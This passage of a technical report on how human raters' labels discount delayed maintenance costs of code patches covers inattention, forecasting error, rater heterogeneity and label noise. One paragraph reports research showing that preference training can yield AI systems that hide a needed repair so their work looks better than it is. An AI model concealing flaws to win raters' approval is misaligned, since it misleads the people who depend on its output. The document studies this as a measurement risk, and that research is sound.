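Chetty and colleagues addressed the problem of the tags by studying beer sales from 1970 to 2003. States include one beer tax in the shelf price and add another at the till. Sales responded much less to the till tax, giving it an implied weight of 0.06. That supports the finding that people overlook taxes at the till, but both weights are imprecise. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2016), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, put the standard error at about 0.18 for the supermarket figure and 0.67 for the beer figure.

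Some raters will also fail to take in what researchers tell them. In Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's experiment, 29% of the 4,328 people who finished couldn't correctly answer questions about which tax rate applied to their choices. If 29% of raters ignored the notice about the repair, the disclosed shares would be 21.0% and 23.3%, and the ratio formula would give a discount rate of 0.0012 a day even though nobody discounts.

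Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse two rules by which a person might choose when she attends to each feature of a product only some of the time. They prove that choices alone can reveal both her preferences and her attention, provided that researchers see her choose when only one feature is involved. They infer her attention from how often she accepts a single option rather than choosing nothing. Most preference labels provide neither kind of evidence. Each patch combines the repair with the quality of the fix, and a rater who has missed the repair must still choose a patch, so her label looks like any other.

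### Differences in attention

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones analysed 2,998 people from 45 states, who named the highest shelf price they would pay for each of 20 household products. Some faced their local sales tax, others faced triple that tax, and everyone also made the choices without tax. On average, people gave the ordinary tax 25% of its proper weight and the tripled tax just under 50%. They knew their local rate well, guessing 7.05% on average when the average true rate was 7.32%.

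The weight people gave the tax varied widely around the average. After making their choices, people who had faced a tax said whether they would have named higher prices without it. The 38% who answered "no" had given the tax a weight close to zero, the 56% who answered "maybe a little" about 0.5, and the 6% who answered "yes" about 1. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones also prove that no amount of data on total sales is enough to determine how widely these weights vary between people.

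With pooled labels, a detection probability of 64% could mean that each rater notices about 64% of repairs, or that about 64% of raters notice all of them and the rest notice none. Distinguishing between these requires repeated labels from the same raters.

A partial weight, such as the 0.5 of the middle group, is also different from noticing a cost half the time. If every rater notices the repair but gives it less thought the later it is due, an attention weight θ(d) multiplies its cost:

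$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta q - \kappa\,\theta(d)\,D(d)\,c .$$

The labels then determine only the product of θ and D. A disclosure arm can still separate the two if it raises θ to 1, but a method that depends on some raters missing the repair entirely can't.

### Very large repairs

One such method needs no disclosure. A rater who notices a repair and discounts it will still reject patch A if the repair is large enough, but one who doesn't notice it will choose patch A half the time, even if the repair would take a year. As the repair grows, patch A's share of choices therefore falls towards a floor of (1 − π)/2. The table compares the accounts for repairs due in 90 days.

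| Hours of repair | Share for patch A if only discounted | Share if only overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 8 | 16.8% | 22.0% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 18.2% |

The two accounts give the same prediction for a four-hour repair and very different predictions for a 40-hour one, so a modest number of labels on large repairs would distinguish them. Researchers could try this with an existing dataset if it included a few patches that needed very large repairs. If the patches differ in quality, a rater who misses the repair chooses patch A with probability Λ(Δq) instead of a half, and the floor becomes (1 − π)Λ(Δq).

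The method assumes that a large repair is as easy to overlook as a small one, but the tripled tax is good reason to doubt this. If raters notice 64% of four-hour repairs but 95% of 40-hour ones, the floor is only 2.5%, so an analyst would see almost no sign that raters had overlooked repairs and might wrongly conclude that they had discounted the four-hour ones.

Raters who overlook nothing can also produce a floor if they sometimes click at random, and a lapse rate of 36% would match the 18.2% in the table. Random clicking should produce the same floor for visibly broken patches, so those patches are a useful comparison. Differences in patience are harder to rule out. If 36% of raters saw the repair but gave no weight to anything more than a month away, and the rest didn't discount at all, the floor would again be about 18%.

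### Asking raters what they saw

Researchers can also ask raters which problems they noticed, which takes little effort. In the invented example, 90% would mention the repair due now and 64% the one due in 90 days. In the tax experiment, people's answers about their own attention closely matched the weights in their choices, which suggests that such answers can be informative.

But asking the question shows raters what to look for. Hosking and colleagues found that, for almost every type of error, the link between errors and overall scores was stronger among people who had just checked for errors than among people who hadn't. A rater who has to list maintenance problems after her first comparison will look for them in her second. Researchers can limit this effect by asking only after the last comparison, as Taubinsky and Rees-Jones did, but then they either learn about only one comparison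 per rater or have to rely on each rater's memory of the others.

The rater's answers also depend on her overall opinion of the patch. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different question. Such an answer should be rated low on relevance, but its facts are no less accurate. Annotators still marked more factual errors in it, perhaps because a bad first impression made them expect errors. Likewise, a rater who dislikes patch A's clumsy style may report a maintenance problem that she never found.

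A rater who discounts may instead see the repair, decide that something three months away hardly matters, and leave it off her list. Reported detection would then fall with delay, and researchers would mistake her discounting for oversight. Asking about each problem by name would avoid this but also prompt raters more strongly. The answers are therefore best used as a check on a disclosure arm. If both indicate that detection falls to about 64%, the case for oversight is strong, because emphasis and selective reporting would have to produce the same number by coincidence.

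### Patient raters with poor forecasts

Raters may also notice a repair and care about it fully, but misjudge its size. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that this can look just like impatience. Earlier we used the simplest version of its model, in which a patient rater shrinks her uncertain estimate of a later cost towards zero. In the general version, she can shrink it towards some other average, which gives us a way to test the model.

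If her experience of similar events tells her that their values average μ, her estimate of an event worth u and due in t days is on average

$$\mu + D(t)\,(u-\mu), \qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t} .$$

Here α is the ratio of variances, which was σ²/τ² in the simple version. D(t) is 1 for an event today, so she relies entirely on her own picture of it, and close to zero for a distant event, so she relies almost entirely on the average. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting because D(t) is the hyperbolic discount function even though she does not prefer sooner to later.

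Suppose raters think that a typical patch needs two hours of repair, and α is 0.0056 a day, so that D(90) is two thirds. At 90 days they will on average estimate patch A's four hours as three hours and 20 minutes, and patch B's zero hours as 40 minutes. The difference is two hours and 40 minutes, exactly what a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.0056 would have in mind. The average of two hours cancels in the comparison. (Individual forecasts scatter around these averages, which moves patch A's share slightly closer to 50%, but we can ignore that here.)

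The average no longer cancels out of the comparison when raters know for certain that patch B needs no repair. Suppose patch A needs a one-hour repair. If the repair is due today, raters count it as one hour, and with κ at 0.3 they choose patch A 42.6% of the time. If it is due in 90 days, patient forecasters raise their estimate towards the two-hour average, to one hour and 20 minutes, and patch A's share drops to 40.1%. Discounters count the same repair as 40 minutes, and patch A's share rises to 45.0%. For repairs shorter than average, delay therefore lowers patch A's share among patient forecasters and raises it among discounters, but the changes are so small that detecting them takes a lot of labels.

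Disclosing the repair in stages can also help. Researchers can first tell raters only that a repair will fall due and when, then tell them how many hours it will take. The table gives patch A's share with the repair due now and in 90 days. It assumes that the first notice doesn't change how many hours raters expect, and that they forecast a repair due now without error.

| Account | No disclosure | Date only | Date and hours |
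|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | 23.1% and 31.0% | 20.2% and 20.2% | 20.2% and 20.2% |
| Poorly forecast | 23.1% and 31.0% | 23.1% and 31.0% | 23.1% and 23.1% |
| Discounted | 23.1% and 31.0% | 23.1% and 31.0% | 23.1% and 31.0% |

An experiment that used only the last kind of notice would produce equal shares under both of the first two accounts, so researchers might mistake poor forecasting for overlooking the cost.

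Raters may also misjudge a repair due today. Gabaix and Laibson allow for this by adding a fixed amount of error at every delay. The curve stays hyperbolic, but the ratio formula gives a lower k because it compares the later repair with an immediate one that raters already underestimate. If the fixed error has the same variance as the values, the apparent k is half of α.

Gabaix and Laibson predict less as-if discounting among people with more experience of the subject, more time to think or fewer distractions. They cite experiments in which monkeys seemed to discount at 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all in a foraging task with similar timing. Fagerholm and colleagues' results also fit the prediction, since developers with broader experience discounted less. But the questionnaire stated the library's chance of success and let developers name the saving, so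 they had little to forecast.

Another prediction is that patient forecasters won't want to commit to a plan in advance. They change their plans as a date approaches, just as hyperbolic discounters do, but they do so because they have learnt more. This prediction can't be tested with labels, because a rater chooses only once.

Forecasting errors are probably large for AI-written code. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a study of how such code ages, notes that existing research mainly measures short-term quality and that the long-term effects on maintenance are poorly understood. A careful rater who sees that patch A is badly organised still has little evidence on whether this will add four hours of maintenance or fourteen.

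### What each diagnosis calls for

When raters forecast poorly, their labels give less weight to later costs. This counts toward the implied discount rate, which by definition covers any psychological cause, but it doesn't show how much raters care about the future. Gabaix and Laibson take the same view of their forecasters, who are patient but appear impatient because they lack full information. The distinction is useful even though nobody ever has full information. Researchers can give raters a better estimate of the repair and see whether the rate falls, which a developer needs to know.

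If raters discount later costs because they are impatient themselves, a developer who disagrees can reweight those costs. In the example, this would mean multiplying the penalty for repairs due in 90 days by 1.5.

Reweighting works badly for overlooked costs. When raters notice only 64% of repairs due in 90 days, patch A's share levels off at 18.2% as the repair gets longer, so a reward model that reproduces the labels gives a 40-hour repair a penalty of only 1.5 in log-odds. Multiplying by 1.5, which looked about right for a four-hour repair, raises the penalty to 2.3. Raters who noticed the repair would give it 13.8, so the corrected model would treat 40 hours of work like six and a half. The developer needs labels from people who know about the repair, and can get them by disclosing it, hiring better reviewers, or waiting until it has come due. Reminding raters to look may not be enough,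 since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had clear instructions to check facts and still missed most of the errors.

When raters forecast poorly, reweighting works only if their errors are independent. Averaging over many raters then removes the errors and leaves two thirds of the true difference, and multiplying by 1.5 restores the full difference. If a confident explanation leads all the raters to underestimate the same repair, averaging doesn't help and multiplying enlarges the mistake. Giving raters measured repair times from similar programs deals with both cases.

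Detection can also change once training begins. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models raters who see only part of what an AI system did, and proves that training on their preferences can produce systems that make their work look better than it is. In the patch example, a system that hides the repair raises patch A's share from 31% to 50%, the same gain it would get from writing code that needs no repair. A detection probability measured before training may therefore be too high for outputs produced afterward, so researchers should measure it again.

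## Modelling differences between raters

In the worked example, every rater had the same discount rate. Real raters' rates probably differ, as those of the developers who filled in the questionnaires did, and a single rate fitted to everybody's labels may not match any individual rater's.

### What pooling does to the rate

Suppose half the raters do not discount and half discount exponentially at 0.01 a day. At 90 days, the patient raters give a repair a weight of 1 and the impatient ones give it 0.41. The average is 0.70, which implies an exponential rate of 0.0039 a day. At a year, the weights are 1 and 0.03, and their average of 0.51 implies a rate of 0.0018 a day.

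Each rater discounts at a constant rate, but the group's average looks hyperbolic. By a delay of one year, the impatient raters already give outcomes almost no weight, so the average weight stops falling. An analyst who only had labels for delays up to 90 days would forecast a one-year weight of 0.24 with an exponential curve or 0.37 with a hyperbolic one, both much too low.

There is a simple formula if the raters' rates follow a gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves for positive numbers. With a mean rate of ρ̄ and a standard deviation of ω, the average weight is

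$$\bar D(d) = \left(1+\frac{\omega^2}{\bar\rho}\,d\right)^{-\bar\rho^2/\omega^2} ,$$

and at delay d it is falling at a rate of

$$\frac{\bar\rho}{1+(\omega^2/\bar\rho)\,d} .$$

The group's discount rate starts at the mean of the raters' rates and falls with delay, faster the more the raters differ. When ω equals ρ̄, the group's curve is exactly hyperbolic, with k = ρ̄. The algebra is the same as for a single rater who is unsure how soon a program will disappear, an idea that the blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) traces to a 1998 paper by Sozou.

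Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this reasoning to 2,160 economists' opinions about the right rate for cost-benefit analysis. Their opinions varied so much that the effective rate for society fell substantially over time, even if each economist believed in a constant rate. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, prove that adding up the utilities of people with different discount rates always produces a present bias. In their experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed this bias. A pooled curve that drops steeply at first is therefore weak evidence that any individual rater is biased towards the present.

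In the table, the mean rate is 0.005 a day in every pool, and the standard deviation is also 0.005 in the last three.

| Pool of raters | Average weight at 90 days | Average weight at 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody at 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Log-normal spread | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Gamma spread | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Half at zero, half at 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The last three pools are almost indistinguishable at 90 days but differ greatly at a year, because by then the average depends mainly on how many raters barely discount.

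### Averaging choices instead of weights

Labels record choices, so an analyst who pools them averages shares instead of discount factors. This adds a second distortion, because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an approximation for it. If x is a rater's log-odds of choosing patch A and x̄ is the average across raters, the pooled share is roughly

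$$\Lambda(\bar x) + \tfrac12\,\Lambda''(\bar x)\,\mathrm{Var}(x) .$$

When most raters reject patch A, the curvature Λ″ is positive, so disagreement among raters moves the pooled share towards 50%. This makes the repair seem less important than it is to the average rater.

The effect on the discount rate depends on what the raters disagree about. In the pool with discount rates of zero and 0.01 a day, the raters agree about a repair due now and disagree about later ones, so only the later coefficients shrink. With κ at 0.3 and four hours of repair, patch A's pooled share is 23.1% if the repair is due now, 30.6% at 90 days and 36.2% at a year. The ratio formula gives a discount rate of 0.0042 a day over 90 days and 0.0021 a day over a year. Both are slightly higher than the rates implied by the average weights.

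Suppose instead that all raters discount at 0.0045 but disagree about how much the repair itself matters. A repair due now lowers the log-odds by 0.4 for half of them and by 2.0 for the other half. The disagreement is largest for the immediate repair, so its coefficient shrinks most, and the ratio formula gives 0.0037 instead of 0.0045.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that when people disagree, training on pooled comparisons can rank the same outputs differently depending on which alternatives they are compared with. In its analysis of Pew Research Center survey questions, changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking in 306 of 1,519 cases. Two companies with identical raters could therefore estimate different pooled discount rates if one showed its raters larger repairs.

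### A model with parameters for each rater

A hierarchical model avoids these distortions by giving each rater her own parameters and assuming that they come from a common population distribution. Let comparison i offer patch A with c hours of repair due in d days, against a patch B that needs none. The probability that rater j chooses patch A is

$$p_{ij} = \pi_j(d_i)\,\Lambda\!\left(\frac{\Delta q_i-\kappa_j e^{-\rho_j d_i}c_i}{s_j}\right) + \big(1-\pi_j(d_i)\big)\,\Lambda\!\left(\frac{\Delta q_i}{s_j}\right) .$$

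This is the earlier detection mixture with a subscript j on everything that varies between people: the discount rate ρ, the weight κ of an hour due now, the detection probability π and the noise scale s. Detection can fall with delay according to

$$\ln\frac{\pi_j(d)}{1-\pi_j(d)} = a_j - b\,d ,$$

where a is the rater's general alertness and b is a decline that all raters share. The population distribution is

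$$(\ln\rho_j,\ \ln\kappa_j,\ a_j,\ \ln s_j) \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu,\Sigma) .$$

The vector μ holds the four means, and Σ holds the variances and covariances. Each covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. We fix the mean of ln s at zero to set the unit of the scores. This leaves b, three means, four standard deviations and six correlations to estimate.

Modelling the logarithm of ρ as normally distributed keeps every rate positive and gives the population a long tail of impatient raters. With a median of 0.0045 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, about two thirds of raters have rates between 0.0017 and 0.012, or half-lives between 57 and 419 days. The mean rate is 0.0074, well above the median, so researchers should say which one they report.

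The correlations also affect the pooled result. In the earlier example of patient and impatient halves, suppose a repair due now lowers the log-odds by 0.6 in one half and 1.8 in the other. The average penalty at 90 days is 55% of the immediate one if the impatient raters mind repairs more, and 85% if the patient raters do, even though the mix of discount rates is the same in both cases.

Estimating κ and s separately requires some pairs that differ in immediate quality. A rater with κ = 0.3 and s = 1 and a rater with κ = 0.6 and s = 2 will label patches of equal quality in the same way. On a repair-free pair with a quality gap of 1, however, the first chooses the better patch 73% of the time and the second 62%. This comparison assumes that both raters value immediate quality equally, since one who cared less about it would look noisier. Separating detection from discounting still requires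 a disclosure arm or a range of repair sizes.

### Partial pooling

Estimating each rater separately often fails. Suppose a rater labels two immediate repairs and two later ones, and chooses patch B every time. All her estimated log-odds are infinite, so the ratio formula can't produce an estimate. Pooling all raters produces one but hides the differences between them. A hierarchical model uses partial pooling, which is a compromise between the two.

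Suppose a rater's own labels give an estimate of ln ρ with error variance v, and the population has mean μ and variance σ² on the same scale. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate for her is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+v}\,\ln\hat\rho_j + \frac{v}{\sigma^2+v}\,\mu .$$

With few labels, v is large and the population mean dominates. Let the population median be 0.0045 and σ² be 1, and let the rater's own labels suggest a rate of 0.02. If v is 4, her partially pooled estimate is 0.0061. If she gives many more labels and v falls to 0.25, it is 0.0148. The model treats an extreme rate from a handful of labels as mostly luck, which is usually right. (A later section deals with how many labels each rater should give.)

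These individual estimates are less spread out than the true rates, so a histogram of them would understate how much raters differ. When v is 4, their standard deviation is less than half that of the true rates. The model estimates σ directly, so σ is the better figure to report.

Reward-model researchers have started using the same idea. *PEBS* (2026) shrinks estimates of how each rater uses the rating scale, and points out that a naively pooled model fits an average rater who may not exist. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a quality parameter for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) gives chatbots different scores for raters of different ages, ethnicities and political groups, then reweights the groups to match the census. A similar method could pull a programmer's estimated discount rate towards that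 of programmers with similar experience, then reweight the raters to resemble the users.

### Hierarchical studies of choices about money

Psychologists already fit models like this to choices about money, usually with many more choices per person than a labelling project would collect. *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* (Lukinova and Erlich, 2026) fitted a hierarchical hyperbolic model to 24,277 choices by 41 people in Shanghai. Over three sessions, they chose between four coins now and other amounts after delays measured in seconds, days or weeks. The model gave each person a discount rate for each task and a noise scale. People who were impatient over days were also impatient over weeks (a correlation of 0.96), but less reliably so over seconds (0.46).

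In the choices about days, average ln k fell from about −3.0 in the first session to −4.5 in the third, so the delay that halved a reward's value rose from 20 days to 93. People did the day task alongside a seconds task in the first two sessions and alongside a weeks task in the third. Lukinova and Erlich suggest that this change of context could explain the greater patience, although people also had more practice by then. If raters react in the same way, they may give a 90-day repair more weight in a batch with one-year repairs than in a batch with repairs due tomorrow.

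*Temporal discounting in adolescents and adults with Tourette syndrome* (Schüller, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) has less data per person, with 50 choices from each of 38 adolescents and 140 from each of 50 adults. Half of the adolescents and half of the adults had Tourette syndrome. The adolescents waited up to a minute for a few cents, and the exponential form fitted their choices better than the hyperbolic. The hierarchical model gave odds of 12.5 to 1 that adolescents with Tourette's discounted less than the others, whereas a simple comparison of how often the two groups waited found no clear difference (p = 0.29). The odds are less impressive than they sound, because they correspond to a probability of about 93% and compare only less discounting with more, ignoring the possibility of no difference.

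### Choosing priors

Bayesian fitting also needs a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the labels. Published estimates can guide the prior for the median rate. Lukinova and Erlich's averages correspond to k of 0.050 and 0.011 per day, the human controls in the money survey mentioned earlier had 0.013, and the developers' 70% a year is about 0.0019 per day. A prior centred on 0.01, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale, puts 95% of its probability between 0.0005 and 0.19, a range that includes all of these estimates. Some of the estimates are hyperbolic rates and others are exponential, but the prior is wide enough that this makes little difference.

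An even wider prior can imply implausible raters. If individual log rates had a standard deviation of 5 around the same centre, more than two thirds of raters would give a 90-day repair either over 95% or under 5% of the weight they would give an immediate one. Researchers can discover this by simulating labels from the prior before they collect any.

A half-normal prior (the positive half of a bell curve) with scale 1 on the standard deviations allows large differences between raters without assuming them. Analysts commonly give the correlations an LKJ prior, which can mildly favour weak correlations. A normal prior on alertness a, with mean zero and standard deviation 1.5, gives most raters between a 5% and 95% chance of detecting an immediate repair.

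Studies of choices about money may still be a poor guide to raters' discount rates, because their participants chose for themselves and mostly between gains. A rater who judges what is good for the user may not discount at all, and a prior based only on these studies would pull her estimated rate upwards. The simplest check is to double the prior standard deviations and refit the model. If the median rate changes much, the labels contain too little information to determine it.

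### How stable are differences in AI ratings?

A rater's parameters are only useful if they stay stable over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, raters who chose one answer in each pair 80% of the time and the other 20% would be this consistent, so ordinary choice noise could explain the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one person scored the same chatbot answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. But the paper selected inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

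That person's ratings and the best evidence on lasting differences both come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers in 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of its ratings from 1,396 people. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 0.23 units higher, where a unit is one standard deviation of a person's own ratings. The weight on length varied substantially between people, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

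Yet the individual weights were almost impossible to recover. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average across 12 features. Simulations showed that, with a median of six conversations per person, even real differences of the estimated size would give a correlation of only 0.04 for length. But the hierarchical model still detected the spread in length weights in all 50 simulated datasets that contained it, and its average estimate was almost exactly right.

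An individual rater's discount rate should be even harder to estimate, because it depends on the ratio of two coefficients. With only a few labels from each rater, researchers may be able to estimate how much discount rates vary between raters, but probably can't identify which raters are patient.

Personal information also added little to Chen and colleagues' predictions. The most useful kind raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original participants back after two years to talk to chatbots without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a chatbot trained on PRISM ratings to a generic one, but training it on each person's own preferences was only marginally better than training it on everybody's. These results favour a population estimate over thousands of personal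 ones, though neither study measured discounting.

### Raters who don't discount, and distinct types

A log-normal distribution only allows positive rates, but some raters may have a rate of zero or below. Three developers in the original questionnaire study apparently didn't discount, and raters who expect repairs to grow could have negative rates.

One remedy is to add a group of raters with ρ = 0 and estimate its size. This works only if the delays are long enough, because a rater with a rate of 0.0002 still gives a repair 93% of its weight after a year and looks much like one who doesn't discount. A separate group can also make the fit unstable. *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression* (Kim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of modelling reading scores from 44 children, some of whom had perfect scores. The method with a separate component for perfect scores had about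 five times the squared error of the other two, apparently because only children without dyslexia had perfect scores. The same could happen here if only senior programmers had a rate of zero and the model used seniority to predict which raters do.

Another remedy is to give ρ itself a normal distribution. With a mean of 0.0045 and a standard deviation of 0.004, 13% of raters would have negative rates. A normal distribution works with the exponential form but not the hyperbolic form, where a k of −0.005 makes the weight infinite at 200 days.

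Raters may also fall into distinct types, such as those who apply a company rule and those who go by their own patience. These types are hard to find when labels aren't linked to raters. Fang and colleagues describe a proof that two different mixtures of Bradley-Terry raters can produce identical choice frequencies. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses a weaker standard, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that make up a vanishingly small part of the possible parameter values. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that recovering an unrestricted distribution of rater types requires rankings of at least three responses.

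Differences between raters are easier to model when each label is linked to its rater. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), each user has a score for each item, which is how often she preferred it minus how often she rejected it. Users with the same tastes tend to have similar scores. For the patches, a useful score would be how often each rater chose patch A at each delay.

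### Datasets without rater identifiers

Many existing datasets don't record who gave each label. For patches A and B, identical raters with a freely chosen discount factor at each delay can then produce the same shares as any varied pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* similarly proves that no estimator in a broad class can reliably estimate the variance between people from anonymous labels. Analysts can still report an implied rate for the pool, but they should say that its shape over different delays may come from differences between raters.

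A small set of repeated labels helps measure lasting differences between raters. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that these differences can be measured by comparing how often two raters disagree about a pair with how often one rater disagrees with herself when she sees it again. If a rater's two answers are independent apart from her lasting views, the first frequency exceeds the second by twice the variance of the raters' choice probabilities.

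In the half-patient pool, two raters disagree about a 90-day repair 42.5% of the time, and one rater asked twice disagrees with herself 41.4% of the time. A large difference in discount rates therefore produces a gap of only 1.1 percentage points. At a year the gap is 3.4 points, so long delays are better for detecting the difference. A rater who remembers her first answer will agree with herself too often, which makes the gap look bigger.

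### Prompts as a second source of variation

Raters may also discount differently from one prompt to the next. The same programmer might ignore next year's repairs in a throwaway script and worry about them in a payroll system. To allow for this, researchers can split the log rate for rater j on prompt t into three parts:

$$\ln\rho_{jt} = \mu_\rho + u_j + w_t .$$

Here μ_ρ is the population mean, and u and w are the rater's and the prompt's deviations from it. If each rater sees only one prompt and no two raters see the same prompt, the labels determine only the sum of u and w. Separating them therefore requires several raters per prompt and several prompts per rater.

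In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the weights on most features varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. People also favoured long answers more when they had written a long prompt, so someone who always writes long prompts could seem to have a lasting preference for long answers. Allowing for this effect barely changed the estimated differences between people. If a model of discounting leaves out prompt effects, a rater who happened to get the throwaway scripts could similarly appear impatient.

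### Checking the population distribution

Posterior predictive checks can reveal when a fitted model matches the average shares but has the wrong distribution of raters. Researchers draw parameter values from the posterior distribution, which describes which values are plausible given the labels, and simulate new labels from each draw. They then compare the simulated and real labels on some feature that the fit doesn't match automatically.

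Comparing predicted and actual shares at **a delay left out of the fit** is a good test of the low end of the distribution. Suppose the true pool is half patient and half impatient, and researchers fit a log-normal population to labels on repairs due now and in 90 days. The log-normal pool in the table would fit well, because it predicts that 30.8% choose patch A at 90 days and the true share is 30.6%. But it predicts 41% at a year, when the true share is 36%.

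The spread between raters also helps to distinguish these populations. If each rater labels 20 one-year repairs, the number of times a rater chooses patch A has a standard deviation of 2.1 when all raters are alike, 2.5 in the log-normal pool and 3.3 in the half-patient pool. A histogram of these counts may also show two humps, which a log-normal population can't reproduce.

Researchers can test the model's correlations by comparing each rater's answers at different delays. They can check whether raters who often reject patch A when the repair is due now also reject it when the repair is due in a year, and whether the simulated raters show the same pattern. They can also count the raters whose choices hardly change with delay. If there are many more of them than in the simulations, the model probably needs a group that doesn't discount, although this count would also include raters who choose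 at random.

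## Label noise and how it biases the rate

A rater who clicks without reading chooses patch A about as often whether its repair is due now or in a year, so her labels make her look perfectly patient. Other kinds of noise make raters look more impatient than they are. Collecting more labels doesn't correct either error, because the noise shifts the average share of labels favoring a patch as well as adding random variation around it.

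### Ordinary variability and random lapses

Ordinary choice variability, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for, cancels from the ratio if it is equally large at every delay.

A lapse is a label that a rater gives without regard to the content of the outputs. If a share ε of labels are lapses and they fall evenly on both patches, a true share p becomes

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} .$$

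When raters click at random, they pick the patch they would have chosen anyway half the time, so a lapse rate of 20% has the same effect as flipping 10% of the labels.

Suppose patch A needs a ten-hour repair. With κ at 0.3 and the usual discounting, the repair lowers the log-odds by 3 if it is due now and by 2 if it is due in 90 days, a ratio of 0.67. Raters choose patch A 4.7% of the time in the first case and 11.9% in the second. If 10% of labels are flipped, these shares become 13.8% and 19.5%, and the fitted reductions in log-odds are 1.83 and 1.42. Their ratio is 0.77, so the apparent discount rate is 0.0029 a day instead of 0.0045. The table repeats the calculation for other repairs.

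| Hours of repair | True coefficients, now and at 90 days | Fitted coefficients | Fitted ratio | Apparent rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.24 and 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.92 and 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 3 and 2 | 1.83 and 1.42 | 0.77 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 6 and 4 | 2.18 and 2.05 | 0.94 | 0.0007 |

Lapses pull every share towards 50% by the same proportion. Near 50%, log-odds are almost proportional to the distance from 50%, so both coefficients shrink by about a fifth and their ratio barely changes. Further from 50%, patch A's share can't fall below 10%, however long the repair, so no fitted coefficient can exceed 2.2. The larger coefficient then shrinks by a larger fraction, which makes discounting look weaker than it is. Very long repairs, which earlier helped to reveal overlooked costs, are therefore the worst for estimating the rate when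 some raters are careless.

Lapses also make the apparent discount rate rise with delay. For raters who discount the ten-hour repair exponentially, the apparent rate is 0.0029 a day over the first 90 days and 0.0041 between 90 days and a year. Hyperbolic discounting makes the rate fall with delay, so careless labels can hide a real present bias.

### Position effects

Some judges favour whichever output comes first, or whichever comes second. If ψ is the advantage of the first position, the log-odds of choosing the first output are

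$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u_{\text{first}} - u_{\text{second}} + \psi .$$

When patch A always comes first, the position bias ψ distorts the estimated discount rate in the same way as an unmeasured difference in quality, so even a small bias matters.

Randomising the order removes this error, but averaging over both orders still makes a judge look less sensitive to quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models that judge pairs of answers. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, the fitted sensitivity is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. A judge that picks the first one 73% of the time has a D of 0.46 and loses about a fifth of its apparent sensitivity. Among 15 judges tested on fresh prompts, the observed shrinkage closely followed this formula, with a correlation of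 0.99 on a log scale.

If both coefficients are small, a position effect shrinks them by the same proportion and leaves the discount rate unaffected. With larger coefficients, the error is in the opposite direction from the one lapses cause, because a lean towards one position matters less when the preference is strong. A position effect of ψ = 1 reduces the ten-hour repair's coefficients from 3 and 2 to 2.61 and 1.67, so their ratio drops to 0.64 and the apparent rate rises to 0.0049. This assumes a mild lean in every comparison. A rater who always takes the first patch without reading is lapsing, and in a randomised study her labels lower the pool's apparent discount rate.

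The evidence on the size of position effects comes from language models, so it may not hold for people. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found the opposite bias. Its judges agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred response came first and 69.3% when it came second. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the order decided between 8% and 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Because position effects vary this much, they should be measured separately for each pool of raters.

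### Noise that grows with delay

A repair due in 90 days may be harder to think about than one due today. If so, the noise scale s depends on the delay, and it no longer cancels. Under exponential discounting, the ratio formula gives

$$\hat\rho = \rho + \frac{\ln\big(s(d_2)/s(d_1)\big)}{d_2-d_1} .$$

If judgements about the 90-day repair are 1.2 times as noisy as those about the immediate one, a true rate of 0.0045 appears as 0.0065. If they are 1.5 times as noisy, raters who don't discount at all appear to have a rate of 0.0045. Lapses that become more common with delay also overstate discounting. With no lapses for an immediate four-hour repair and 20% for one at 90 days, a true rate of 0.0045 appears as 0.0072.

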